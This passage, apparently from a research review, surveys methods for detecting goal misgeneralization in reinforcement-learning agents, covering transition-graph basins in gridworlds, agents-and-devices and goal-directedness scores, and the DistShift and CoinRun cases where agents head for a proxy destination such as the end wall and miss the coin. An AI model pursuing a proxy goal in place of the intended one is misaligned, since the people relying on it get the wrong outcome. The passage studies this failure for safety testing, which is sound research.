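The intention value is hard to interpret because it combines the agent's choice of actions with what the environment makes possible, as Montese (2026) explains in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. A high value may mean that the agent strongly favors the outcome or only that the outcome is easy to reach, and a low value may mean that the agent is indifferent or that something is in its way. To address this, Montese is developing a second measure called "potential intention", which is the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil the desire.

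This amounts to comparing the agent's probability of reaching the goal with its potential intention, the highest probability that any policy could achieve. In the corner example, the potential intention for the target is 1 because nothing prevents the agent from turning toward it at the junction, but the agent reaches it within 500 steps with probability 0.26. For an agent behind a locked door, both values would be low. The tester should calculate the potential intention with the simulator rather than from the log alone. If the agent never turned toward the cheese in any recorded episode, the logged graph has no path to the cheese, so the potential intention would be 0 even though the way was open.

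To detect goal misgeneralization, the tester would register the intended goal and every suspected proxy as desires and compare their values on a distinguishing level. This only covers proxies that someone has thought of. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit when they applied the method to driving in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. In one scene, the best action for changing lanes was to accelerate and turn right, but the car braked. They suggest that braking probably served another desire that they had not included. A tester who finds long stretches of competent behavior that no registered desire explains should suspect that a goal is missing from the list.

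## Gridworld agents whose whole graph was computed

On a small grid with deterministic moves, a tester can build the agent's complete graph without recording any play, by querying the trained network at every square and noting where the agent would go next. Dash built 7,760 graphs this way, one for each pairing of a trained network with a goal. This is the closest direct test of the method so far, although Dash studied why agents fail to reach a goal, not whether they were pursuing a different one.

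Exact graphs are also possible outside gridworlds. *COOL-MC* (2026) derives the Markov chain of a policy for maintaining a network of bridges and analyzes it with probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a system is to satisfy a given property. The user has to specify that property first, whereas Dash's analysis lists every place where the agent ends up.

### Training and evaluation

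Dash's agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Each training episode has a random starting square and a random goal square. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. On the open 8×8 grid, the episode ends after 16 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Opposite corners of that grid are 14 steps apart, so the longest trips leave only two steps for detours.

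The network is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives the goal as an input along with the agent's position. It outputs one number, $V(s,g)$, an estimate of the discounted future reward from square $s$ when the goal is $g$. The agent chooses whichever of its four moves leads to the square with the highest value. During training, it instead moves at random on a fraction of steps, which falls from 100% to 5%.

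Dash trained 20 networks from different random seeds in each of five settings, with 500 episodes per network. In the main setting, an open 8×8 grid, all goals were equally likely and the training used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each value toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next square. The other settings were:

- the same grid with Monte Carlo learning, which adjusts each value toward the discounted reward that the agent actually went on to earn;
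- the same grid with 70% of the training goals on the edge;
- an 8×8 grid with internal walls and a narrow passage;
- an open 12×12 grid.

The last two had a limit of 24 steps. After training, Dash switched off the random moves and ran every network from every start to every goal.

### One next square for every square

For a given goal $g$, the trained policy $\pi_g$ and the rules of the grid $T$ together determine the next square:

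$$f_g(s)=T(s,\pi_g(s))$$

Every square therefore has exactly one arrow leading out of it, which makes the graph a functional graph. As with any deterministic policy on a finite grid, every path ends in an attractor, which is either a fixed point, where the arrow leads back to the same square, or a cycle. Dash treats the goal as a fixed point because the episode ends there.

An invented 3×3 grid shows how to find the basins. Number the squares 1 to 9 from left to right, starting with the top row, and put the goal in square 3, the top right corner. Suppose that training has produced these values:

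| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Next square | 4 | 3 | goal | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The agent steps from square 2 into the goal. From squares 6 and 8 it goes to square 9, the bottom right corner, where it pushes against the wall forever because no neighboring square has a higher value. From squares 1 and 7 it goes to square 4, then moves back and forth between 4 and 5. The nine squares fall into three basins: {2, 3} for the goal, {6, 8, 9} for the corner and {1, 4, 5, 7} for the loop.

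Dash's rule for choosing moves allows no other kinds of trap, unless two squares have the same value. When the agent moves from square A to square B, it could always step back, so the square it picks after B must have a value at least as high as A's. The value therefore never falls over any two steps. In a loop the agent returns to where it began, so the value can't rise either, and the square after B has to be A. An agent that never reaches the goal must therefore end up alternating between two squares or standing against a wall. Both kinds of trap include a peak, a square with a higher value than any square next to it. In the example, the peaks are squares 5 and 9.

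### Four measures of a graph

Let $S$ be the set of squares, $N(g)$ the squares next to the goal, and $B_g(A)$ the basin of attractor $A$. Dash's main measures are:

- **Local goal support**, the share of the goal's neighbors from which the agent steps directly into the goal:

$$\mathrm{LGS}(g)=\frac{1}{|N(g)|}\sum_{s\in N(g)}\mathbf 1\{f_g(s)=g\}$$

- **Goal basin**, the share of all squares from which the agent eventually reaches the goal:

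$$\beta_g=\frac{|B_g(\{g\})|}{|S|}$$

- **Largest competing basin**, the share of squares in the biggest basin that doesn't belong to the goal:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(g)=\max_{A\neq\{g\}}\frac{|B_g(A)|}{|S|}$$

- **Fragmentation**, the chance that two squares picked at random, with repeats allowed, lie in different basins:

$$\mathrm{Frag}(g)=1-\sum_A\left(\frac{|B_g(A)|}{|S|}\right)^2$$

In the 3×3 example, the goal's neighbors are squares 2 and 6, and only square 2 leads into it, so local support is 0.5. The goal basin contains 2 of the 9 squares (0.22), and the largest competing basin contains 4 (0.44). Fragmentation is $1-(4+9+16)/81\approx0.64$.

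Dash also records success, the share of non-goal starting squares from which the agent reaches the goal within the time limit. In the example, the agent does so only from square 2, so success is 1/8.

### What local support can and cannot predict

If local support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other square, however long it has. The agent moves one square at a time, so it can only enter the goal from a neighboring square whose arrow leads there. With zero local support, no neighbor has such an arrow.

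Full support doesn't guarantee success, because all four neighbors of a goal may lead into it while every square farther out leads to a corner. The goal basin then contains only the goal and its four neighbors, and on an 8×8 grid the agent would succeed from 4 of 63 starts. Milder versions are common in Dash's data. The study lists 322 cases in which all four neighbors led into the goal but the agent reached it from fewer than 75% of starts. The 34 cases in the main setting had an average success rate of 0.587.

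Dash then tested a simple rule that flags a goal as low-success, meaning the agent will reach it from fewer than a quarter of starts, if its local support is 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals it flagged were low-success (precision), and it flagged 92.9% of all low-success goals (recall). Flagging only goals with zero support gave 100% precision, as the proof requires, but only 17.1% recall.

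For one network on the open 8×8 grid, the rule takes 224 one-step checks, compared with 4,032 runs to test every start and goal. The rule also helps separate low-success goals from the others within a single network. In the main setting, a randomly chosen low-success goal had less support than one chosen randomly from the other goals 96.5% of the time on average, counting ties as half, and 92.1% of the time in the worst network.

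High precision is less impressive in settings where failure was common. Dash's figures imply that about 52% of goals in the main setting were low-success, so flagging every goal would have had a precision of 0.52. On the 12×12 grid the share was about 78%, so the rule's precision of 0.939 is a smaller improvement over flagging every goal. The rule's recall there was 0.903, so it missed nearly a tenth of the failures that flagging every goal would have caught.

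### Most graphs do not lead to the goal

Dash sorts the graphs into four classes. A graph is goal-dominant if the goal basin covers at least 75% of squares. It is competitor-dominated if one competing basin covers at least half of the squares and is larger than the goal basin. A remaining graph is fragmented if its fragmentation is at least 0.3 and every competing basin covers less than half of the squares. The rest are classed as "partial or contested". The 3×3 example would be fragmented.

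| Setting | Goal-dominant | Competitor-dominated | Fragmented | Partial or contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, main setting | 34.1% | 50.8% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| 8×8, mostly edge goals | 35.2% | 54.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 8×8, Monte Carlo | 5.7% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| 8×8, internal walls | 11.0% | 36.7% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| 12×12 | 9.6% | 64.9% | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| All 7,760 graphs | 17.4% | 54.1% | 24.5% | 4.0% |

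The combined row is weighted toward the 12×12 grid, which supplies 37% of the graphs because it has more goals. But even in the main setting, only about a third of the graphs are goal-dominant.

The agent reached the goal from 94.4% of starts in goal-dominant graphs and from 7.3% in competitor-dominated ones. In the competitor-dominated graphs, the largest competing basin covered 73.3% of the grid on average and the goal basin covered 8.4%.

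A single network can produce all of these patterns, and an average success rate would not reveal them. With one goal near the middle of the grid, one of Dash's networks succeeded from every start. When the goal was moved one square diagonally, paths from most of the grid ended in a loop elsewhere. With a third goal on the edge of the grid, local support was zero and the paths split among several traps.

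It didn't show in the training scores either. Two networks in the main setting had similar success rates over their last 100 training episodes, 0.49 and 0.53. When Dash tested them from every start to every goal, the first scored 0.26 and the second 0.67.

### How an attractor forms without a proxy goal

Dash's training rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal it was given, yet the graphs contain many other attractors. Errors in the learned values are enough to create them.

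Bagatella and Martius (2023) analyze this kind of error in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*. They define a false peak as a state whose estimated value is higher than that of every other state the agent can reach in one step, although a higher value exists elsewhere. An agent that always moves toward the highest value will stay there if it can. They prove that a correct value function for a goal has no such peaks. On Dash's grids, this is because every square other than the goal has a neighbor one step closer to the goal, and that neighbor should have a higher value.

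In one of their simulated mazes, a false peak trapped the agent in a corner. Its transition graph would look much like that of the mouse Langosco and colleagues trained, which also ends up in a corner while its target is somewhere else. A tester couldn't tell the two cases apart by finding a false peak, because an agent that had learned to value the corner would have a peak there too.

Dash's description of the training suggests another source of error, the value of the goal square itself. No episode starts at the goal and every episode ends on arrival, so training never directly adjusts this value, and the network has to extrapolate it from other squares and other goals. The agent steps into the goal only if the goal's value is higher than that of the alternatives, so if the estimate is too low, the agent turns away from an adjacent goal.

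*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* shows how much of this kind of failure can come from following imperfect values rigidly.

That 2022 paper trained networks to estimate the distance to the goal in planning problems such as stacking blocks and running an elevator. An agent that always moved to the state with the best estimate solved 209 of 269 test problems. With the same estimates, it solved 243 when it could not return to states it had visited. In those extra problems, the estimates were good enough to lead the agent to the goal once it could no longer loop.

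A competing basin's size doesn't prove a purpose either. If every point in a large set maps to a random point, the largest basin contains about 76% of the points on average, according to *Large Components and Trees of Random Mappings* (Mutafchiev and Finch, 2025). The comparison is loose because an agent on a grid can't jump to a random square. If each square of an open 8×8 grid had an arrow for one of the four moves, chosen at random, there would be about 15 traps on average, of which seven would be back-and-forth pairs and eight would be squares whose arrows point into a wall.

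In those eight, the agent pushes against the edge of the grid forever. With so many traps, most basins would be small.

Dash's large competing basins therefore reflect some order in the learned values, most likely because a network tends to give neighboring squares similar values. One error can then become a broad peak in the values that attracts the agent from most of the grid. The agent travels steadily to the wrong place, as an agent with a proxy goal also would.

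### Why these attractors are not evidence of a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization requires a change of environment, but Dash tested the agents on the same grids, starts and goals that training had drawn from. The study also lacks both preconditions that Langosco and colleagues name. The agents had not learned robust skills, and because all goals were equally likely, no other destination earned the same reward as the intended one.

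Even so, 6,409 of the 7,760 graphs (83%) aren't goal-dominant, and in each of these more than a quarter of the squares lead to a non-goal attractor. A tester who treated every unexpected absorbing state or loop as a sign of goal misgeneralization would have raised a false alarm on at least these graphs.

The T-shaped maze shows the opposite problem. Suppose the cheese is in the dead end and the agent always takes its most likely action. The only square next to the cheese is the junction, where the agent turns right, so local support is zero. Four of the five squares lead to the corner, and the graph is competitor-dominated. Dash's classification puts an agent that has learned to seek the corner in the same class as one that has hardly learned anything. The classification is correct that both fail, but other evidence is needed to determine why.

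Many of Dash's attractors are probably due to insufficient training. Average success in the main setting was only 0.44. Each network trained for 500 episodes of at most 16 steps, which is no more than 8,000 steps in total and about eight episodes per goal. Brown and Young trained their maze agents for 3 million steps per stage, though on a different task and with a different algorithm. Dash's results don't show how many of the attractors would remain after longer training.

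The setting with mostly edge goals comes closest to having a proxy, since each edge square was three times as likely to be the goal as each interior square. An agent could have gained a little by drifting toward the edge whatever its goal. Dash reports that success was 0.34 for edge goals, up from 0.31 in the main setting, and 0.37 for interior goals, down from 0.40. But the main-setting figures imply an overall success of about 0.36, while the individual networks give 0.44, so differences this small are weak evidence. Dash's measures don't record where attractors are, so they can't show whether the traps moved toward the edge.

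Dash also had an advantage that a developer looking for a proxy would lack, because all four measures refer to a goal the analyst already knows. They can show that an agent misses the intended goal, but not which goal it has instead. Dash had no suspected proxy to score, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspected one, they also scored their agents on it to check that low scores came from pursuing the proxy and not from incapacity.

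Each network on the open 8×8 grid has 64 graphs, one per goal, so a tester could run a stronger test on the same graphs by checking whether an attractor persists when the goal moves. A square that trapped the agent in many of these graphs would give the tester a specific place to investigate.

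## Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Attractors alone don't show whether an agent in the wrong place has a wrong goal or has lost its skills. Langosco and colleagues scripted both kinds of failure in a gridworld and checked whether a formula could tell them apart.

### Four scripted behaviors

The grid has 20×20 squares, with one fixed starting square and one fixed goal square that stand for training. No agent learned anything on it. The researchers wrote rules that generate four kinds of path:

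- **In-distribution.** The goal is in its training square, and the agent takes a shortest path to it from a random start.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** The goal is in a random square, but the agent still takes a shortest path to the training square.
- **Capability failure.** The goal is in its training square, but the agent starts somewhere random and moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the route from the training start to the goal, it follows that route to the end. This imitates an agent that memorized one route.
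- **Robust.** The goal is in a random square, and the agent takes a shortest path to it.

The in-distribution and misgeneralizing paths come from the same policy. The only difference is that the goal has moved.

### The same policies as graphs

An invented 3×3 version, with squares numbered row by row as before, shows what the transition graphs would look like. In training, the agent starts in square 7 (bottom left) and the goal is in square 3 (top right). The robust and misgeneralizing policies take shortest paths, moving sideways before moving up or down. The memorizing policy follows the route 7, 8, 9, 6, 3 and picks one of the four moves at random in any square off that route. The misgeneralizing and memorizing policies stay in square 3 even if the goal is no longer there.

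| Next square from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in 3, robust | 2 | 3 | goal | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal in 3, misgeneralizing | 2 | 3 | goal | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal in 3, memorizing | random | random | goal | random | random | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal in 1, robust | goal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Goal in 1, misgeneralizing | goal | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
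| Goal in 1, memorizing | goal | random | 3 | random | random | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

While the goal is in square 3, the robust and misgeneralizing policies have identical graphs. Once the goal moves to square 1, every square leads to the goal under the robust policy. Under the misgeneralizing policy, the eight squares other than the goal lead to square 3, so the goal's basin contains only the goal itself.

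The memorizing policy is harder to recognize. From square 7 it takes the same path as the misgeneralizing policy in both levels, so a tester who always used the training start could not tell them apart. Other starts help only partly. With the goal in square 1, the memorizing policy still ends in square 3 with probability 0.8 from square 5 and 0.6 from squares 2 and 4, because its random moves often lead onto the memorized route. A tester can recognize it by its wandering. With the goal back in square 3, it takes 8.7 steps on average from square 1, when two would be enough.

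The wandering is more obvious on a larger grid. A shortest route across an open 20×20 grid covers at most 39 of the 400 squares, so an agent that moves at random for 50 steps will often land outside it.

### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues used a formula from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It compares two explanations of a path, one in which a "device" reacts to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule, and one in which an "agent" chooses moves that bring it to a goal. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. The test therefore doesn't show what happens inside the network.

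Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the path $\tau$ averaged over all the agents under consideration, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ the same for devices. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

For the agents, Langosco and colleagues treated every accessible square as a possible goal and weighted all goals equally. An agent makes a best move toward its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, and the formula averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. As a result, if all $k$ moves so far were best moves toward some goal, the predicted chance that the next move will be too is $(k+1)/(k+2)$.

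In Orseau and colleagues' version, a device responds only to its last move and the type of square in front of it. If it has made the same move all $n$ times it has been in a given situation, the predicted chance that it will do so again is $(n+1)/(n+4)$. The device model therefore fits a path well when the same situation always produces the same move, while the agent model fits better when moves differ between similar-looking squares in a way that makes sense only given the destination.

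Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small maze with four colored balloons as possible goals. The probability that an agent was responsible was 0.00 for a path that ran in circles and for one that turned whenever it met a wall. It was 1.00 for a path straight to a balloon and for one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It was 0.08 for 100 random moves.

Langosco and colleagues got these results for their four behaviors, where a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation:

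| Behavior | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Using the rounded logarithms for the capability failure would give about 0.05 instead of 0.0674. Both explanations of the capability failure are poor. Guessing each of 50 moves at random would score 69.3 on the same scale, so "device" here only means that no goal predicts the path better than chance.

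The misgeneralizing policy and the robust one both score 0.9999, so the probability doesn't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires that the reward be low as well as that the agent explanation fit better on average. The same calculation ranks the possible goals. One path usually fits several goals, because a route to one square is often the start of a route to a square beyond it, but paths from several directions narrow them down.

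These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because shortest paths and random walks are opposite extremes. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply the formula to their trained game agents. They note that choosing a sensible set of possible goals is hard and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

A stuck agent is a more difficult case. Suppose an agent pushes against a wall for $T$ steps, there are 400 possible goal squares, and reaching a goal doesn't end the episode. Pushing against the wall is then the best way to stay in that square, so an agent whose goal is that very square explains the behavior perfectly. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give

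$$p_{\text{agt}}\approx\frac{1}{400\,(T+1)},\qquad p_{\text{dev}}=\frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}$$

The formula gives a probability of 0.53 that the system is an agent after 50 steps, and 0.94 after 200 steps. The longer the system is stuck in an attractor, the more staying there looks like its goal. A tester should therefore apply the formula to the path leading to the attractor and leave out the time spent in it.

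An agent that pursues several goals in turn can be mistaken for a device, which is the opposite error. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the path headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent explanation fitted much better when they allowed the goal to change, but the device explanation fitted better when they allowed only a single fixed goal. Langosco and colleagues allowed only a single fixed goal.

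### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Given a candidate goal $U$, they construct a family of policies $\pi_\beta$ that pursue it with varying competence. At $\beta=0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to perfect. The score is how much better the best-fitting member of the family predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does:

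$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

The paper's simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, it scores 0.19. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

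The same example can show goal misgeneralization. Suppose the cheese was always on the right in training and the mouse learned to go right. In training, the mouse scores 0.69 for both "reach the cheese" and "reach the right end". When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse scores 0 for the cheese and still 0.69 for the right end. A mouse that moves at random scores 0 for both. The score thus distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence, but like the intention value, it requires a named proxy goal and a level where pursuing the proxy differs from pursuing the intended goal.

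MacDermott and colleagues ran two small experiments in CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner while wind blows it toward a cliff. When they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its goal-directedness score fell toward 0. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell, because an easy goal gives less evidence that the agent is aiming at it. When they instead used an algorithm to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one explained them better. A tester who searches for an unknown proxy goal this way could also describe it too narrowly.

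The score is also as high for a policy that perfectly avoids the cheese as for one that always reaches it, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from levels of different lengths aren't directly comparable. The tester must also be able to run other policies in the environment, so a log alone is not enough.

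*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) defines coherence without naming a goal. A policy is coherent if it is more likely to result from picking a random reward function and solving for a policy that maximizes it than from picking actions at random. To estimate which is more likely, Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell reward-maximizing policies from random ones.

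The most informative feature was the number of absorbing states, called self-loops in the paper. Solved policies had fewer. Every state in these environments has an action that leads back to itself, so a random policy has at least 2.5 absorbing states on average. A policy that heads for one resting place has only one. The distance to the nearest self-loop was also informative. A tester can read both features directly from a transition graph. But an undertrained agent whose paths all lead to the same wrong square would also look coherent.

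*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses the same approach and extends it to language models, where the classifier detects whether fine-tuning used feedback on a few tokens or on all of them. This is far from detecting a goal.

Later work has criticized and supplemented these measures but hasn't replaced them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of its objections is that goals can always be described more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now. A corner-seeking mouse raises the same problem, since its goal could be to reach the corner or to go as far up and right as possible. This matters less for a safety test, because the tester needs to predict where the agent will go in deployment, and two descriptions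 that agree on every deployment level are equally good for that.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more favorable to a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates an agent's capabilities and then compares its behavior with the best it could do with them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also treat capability as the main confounder. They write that there is no established method for attributing goals, and they combine behavioral tests with attempts to decode the agent's position, goal and plans from the network's internal activity.

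### The DistShift agent that got stuck

DistShift is a level in MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds. Its goal is always in the top right corner, and the lava is always in the same place. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) uses it to demonstrate SYMPOL, a method that trains a policy as a decision tree, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions.

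The trained agent solved the level consistently, but its tree contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. In one example it followed the wall to the lava and stopped there. In another it passed beside the goal without entering it, then got stuck at the lava. After retraining on levels with random positions, the agent solved them.

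The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, and Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), keeps the label. Getting stuck doesn't support that label, because an agent that stops in front of the lava has reached no alternative goal and lacks the skill to get around it.

The example in which the agent passed the goal is better evidence. The goal was next to the agent and within its field of view, so the agent evidently wasn't looking for it. This rules out the intended goal but doesn't establish a different one. Wall-following is one of Orseau and colleagues' standard examples of a device, since a simple reaction predicts every move without any destination, and this counts against calling it a proxy goal. The agent also trained on only one layout, without the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for robust skills. The successful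 retraining doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' stricter definition either, because that definition requires that a little extra tuning be enough. On this evidence, DistShift is better described as a capability failure in an agent that learned a rule for one layout.

A rough transition graph reconstructed from the published paths would have an absorbing state or a tight loop beside the lava, and this attractor would move with the lava. A careless tester might conclude that the agent seeks lava. A useful follow-up, which the paper does not report, would be to take the lava off the wall route and put the goal in the middle of the room. An agent seeking the goal's old corner would stop there, while a wall-follower would probably continue past it.

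### Checks for a trained agent

The easiest check is to vary the starting position, which exposes memorized routes. However, a maze's layout may funnel even a randomly moving agent into the same dead end, so the tester should run such an agent from the same starts and measure how often it ends up there. Unusual starts can also confuse an otherwise competent agent, so the tester should include starts like those in training.

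The tester can then move the target and each suspected feature separately to see whether the attractor follows some feature from level to level, such as a corner, a wall or an object of a certain color. A drop in score after such a move may only mean that the new level is harder. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked their agents' competence by their scores on non-distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy does not lower the score. An agent that does badly on those levels lacks the skills for the task, whatever its goal.

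An evaluator can also hold difficulty constant. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed grids, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. These changes didn't significantly affect how often their language-model agent succeeded. For the cheese-seeking mouse, a left-right reflection would put the cheese in the upper left corner of an equally difficult maze. If the mouse still went to the upper right, difficulty couldn't be the reason. However, a network that works from images might still fail because mirrored artwork looks unfamiliar.

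An attractor can follow a feature that isn't the agent's goal. In DistShift, for example, an attractor follows the lava because the lava blocks the agent's way. A feature can also attract an agent without being its goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, their agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. It still reached the real goal 98.9% of the time. To separate these cases, the tester can remove the feature and see whether the agent then reaches the intended goal, goes somewhere else or merely wanders.

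The most direct evidence of skill is the efficiency of the agent's paths, which can be measured by dividing the length of the shortest path to the attractor by the number of steps the agent took. In the 3×3 example with the goal in square 3, this ratio is 1 for the misgeneralizing policy from every start, but only about 0.23 for the memorizing policy from square 1, using its average number of steps. For levels with several possible endings, a comment under the post by Xu, Ngo and Soto suggests two further checks. The first is whether the agent always takes the shortest path to the ending it chooses. The second is whether the endings can be ranked so that the agent picks a lower-ranked one only when that one is closer by some fixed number of steps. An agent with a stable proxy goal should pass both checks, while an incompetent one should produce contradictions.

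A tester who names the destination after seeing the path can easily overestimate efficiency, because almost any short, straight walk is an efficient route to wherever it ended. The agents-and-devices test corrects for this by spreading probability over all possible goals. A simpler precaution is to name the suspected destination on one set of levels and measure efficiency on another. Low efficiency doesn't rule out a goal, as the 66-step path to the balloon showed. An undertrained agent can also travel very efficiently to a point where its value estimates peak by mistake. There is no reason to expect such an error at the same feature in every new level, so the tester should look for both efficient paths and a consistent destination.

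## CoinRun: running to the end wall and missing the coin

CoinRun is the best-known example of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end wall. Because the agent keeps its skills and heads for the same place on every level, the failure should be easy to see in a transition graph.

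### What ends an episode

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Only the coin earns a reward. An episode ends when the character collects the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 steps. An optimal player needs 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level.

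Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version, where the coin is worth 10 points, and trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. They tested it on levels where the coin is in a random place that the character can reach.

Collecting the coin ends the episode, but reaching the end wall does not. In training the coin was next to the wall, so the agent had almost no experience of being there without a coin. The recordings on *coinrun videos*, from a replication by Shah and colleagues, show an agent that goes to the end of the level without the coin and earns nothing before time runs out.

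### How often the agent misses the coin

Langosco and colleagues counted goal misgeneralization, where the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level, separately from capability failures, where it dies or gets stuck before reaching either. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins and capability failures on levels like those in training, so the two rates together don't account for all the test episodes.

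An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it when the coin is in its path, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline, even when every coin in training had been at the end wall. Seeing the coin may therefore have had some effect on the agent's behavior.

Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and gave the agent a memory, then tested the agents from ten training runs on 1,000 episodes each. The average reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the agents collected coins mostly by accident.

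Agents often collect the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in CoinRun using Langosco and colleagues' setup, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random among three actions, each a move or jump to the right, collected it in 55.50%.

With 50,000 levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. But it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it survived to run into more coins. Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline than the script because it removes only the sight of the coin, while the script also differs from the agent in skill.

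Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. In Shah and colleagues' replication, an agent trained with the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along each level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. That agent would make a good control for a transition graph, since it has similar skills to the agent that misses the coin but a different goal.

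In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues aimed to fix the agent without using any rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 of the new levels with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person would then choose between them. After 100,000 more steps of training on the coin reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two reward functions, without a human choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

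They present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the better agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They report only the share of coins collected, so it is unclear whether the agent died in those levels, got stuck, or ran to the end wall as before.

### Reconstructing the graph

None of these studies built a transition graph, but their descriptions are detailed enough to sketch one from. The graph has five states: moving, at the coin, at the end wall, dead, and stuck somewhere else. The table gives invented results for 1,000 training levels and 1,000 test levels. The 590 coins in the test column match the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured.

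| After moving, the agent ends up | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| at the coin, beside the end wall | 950 | – |
| at the coin, elsewhere | – | 590 |
| at the end wall, without the coin | – | 370 |
| dead | 38 | 30 |
| stuck somewhere else | 12 | 10 |

In training, the coin and the end wall are a single absorbing state, so the graph can't show which one the agent is heading for. In the test levels they are separate states, and the coin is still absorbing because the rules end the episode there. The end wall is an attractor only in the loose sense, since an agent that samples its actions could eventually move away. But the agent stays there until time runs out, reaching the wall doesn't satisfy the intended goal, and the agent's paths end there in both sets of levels.

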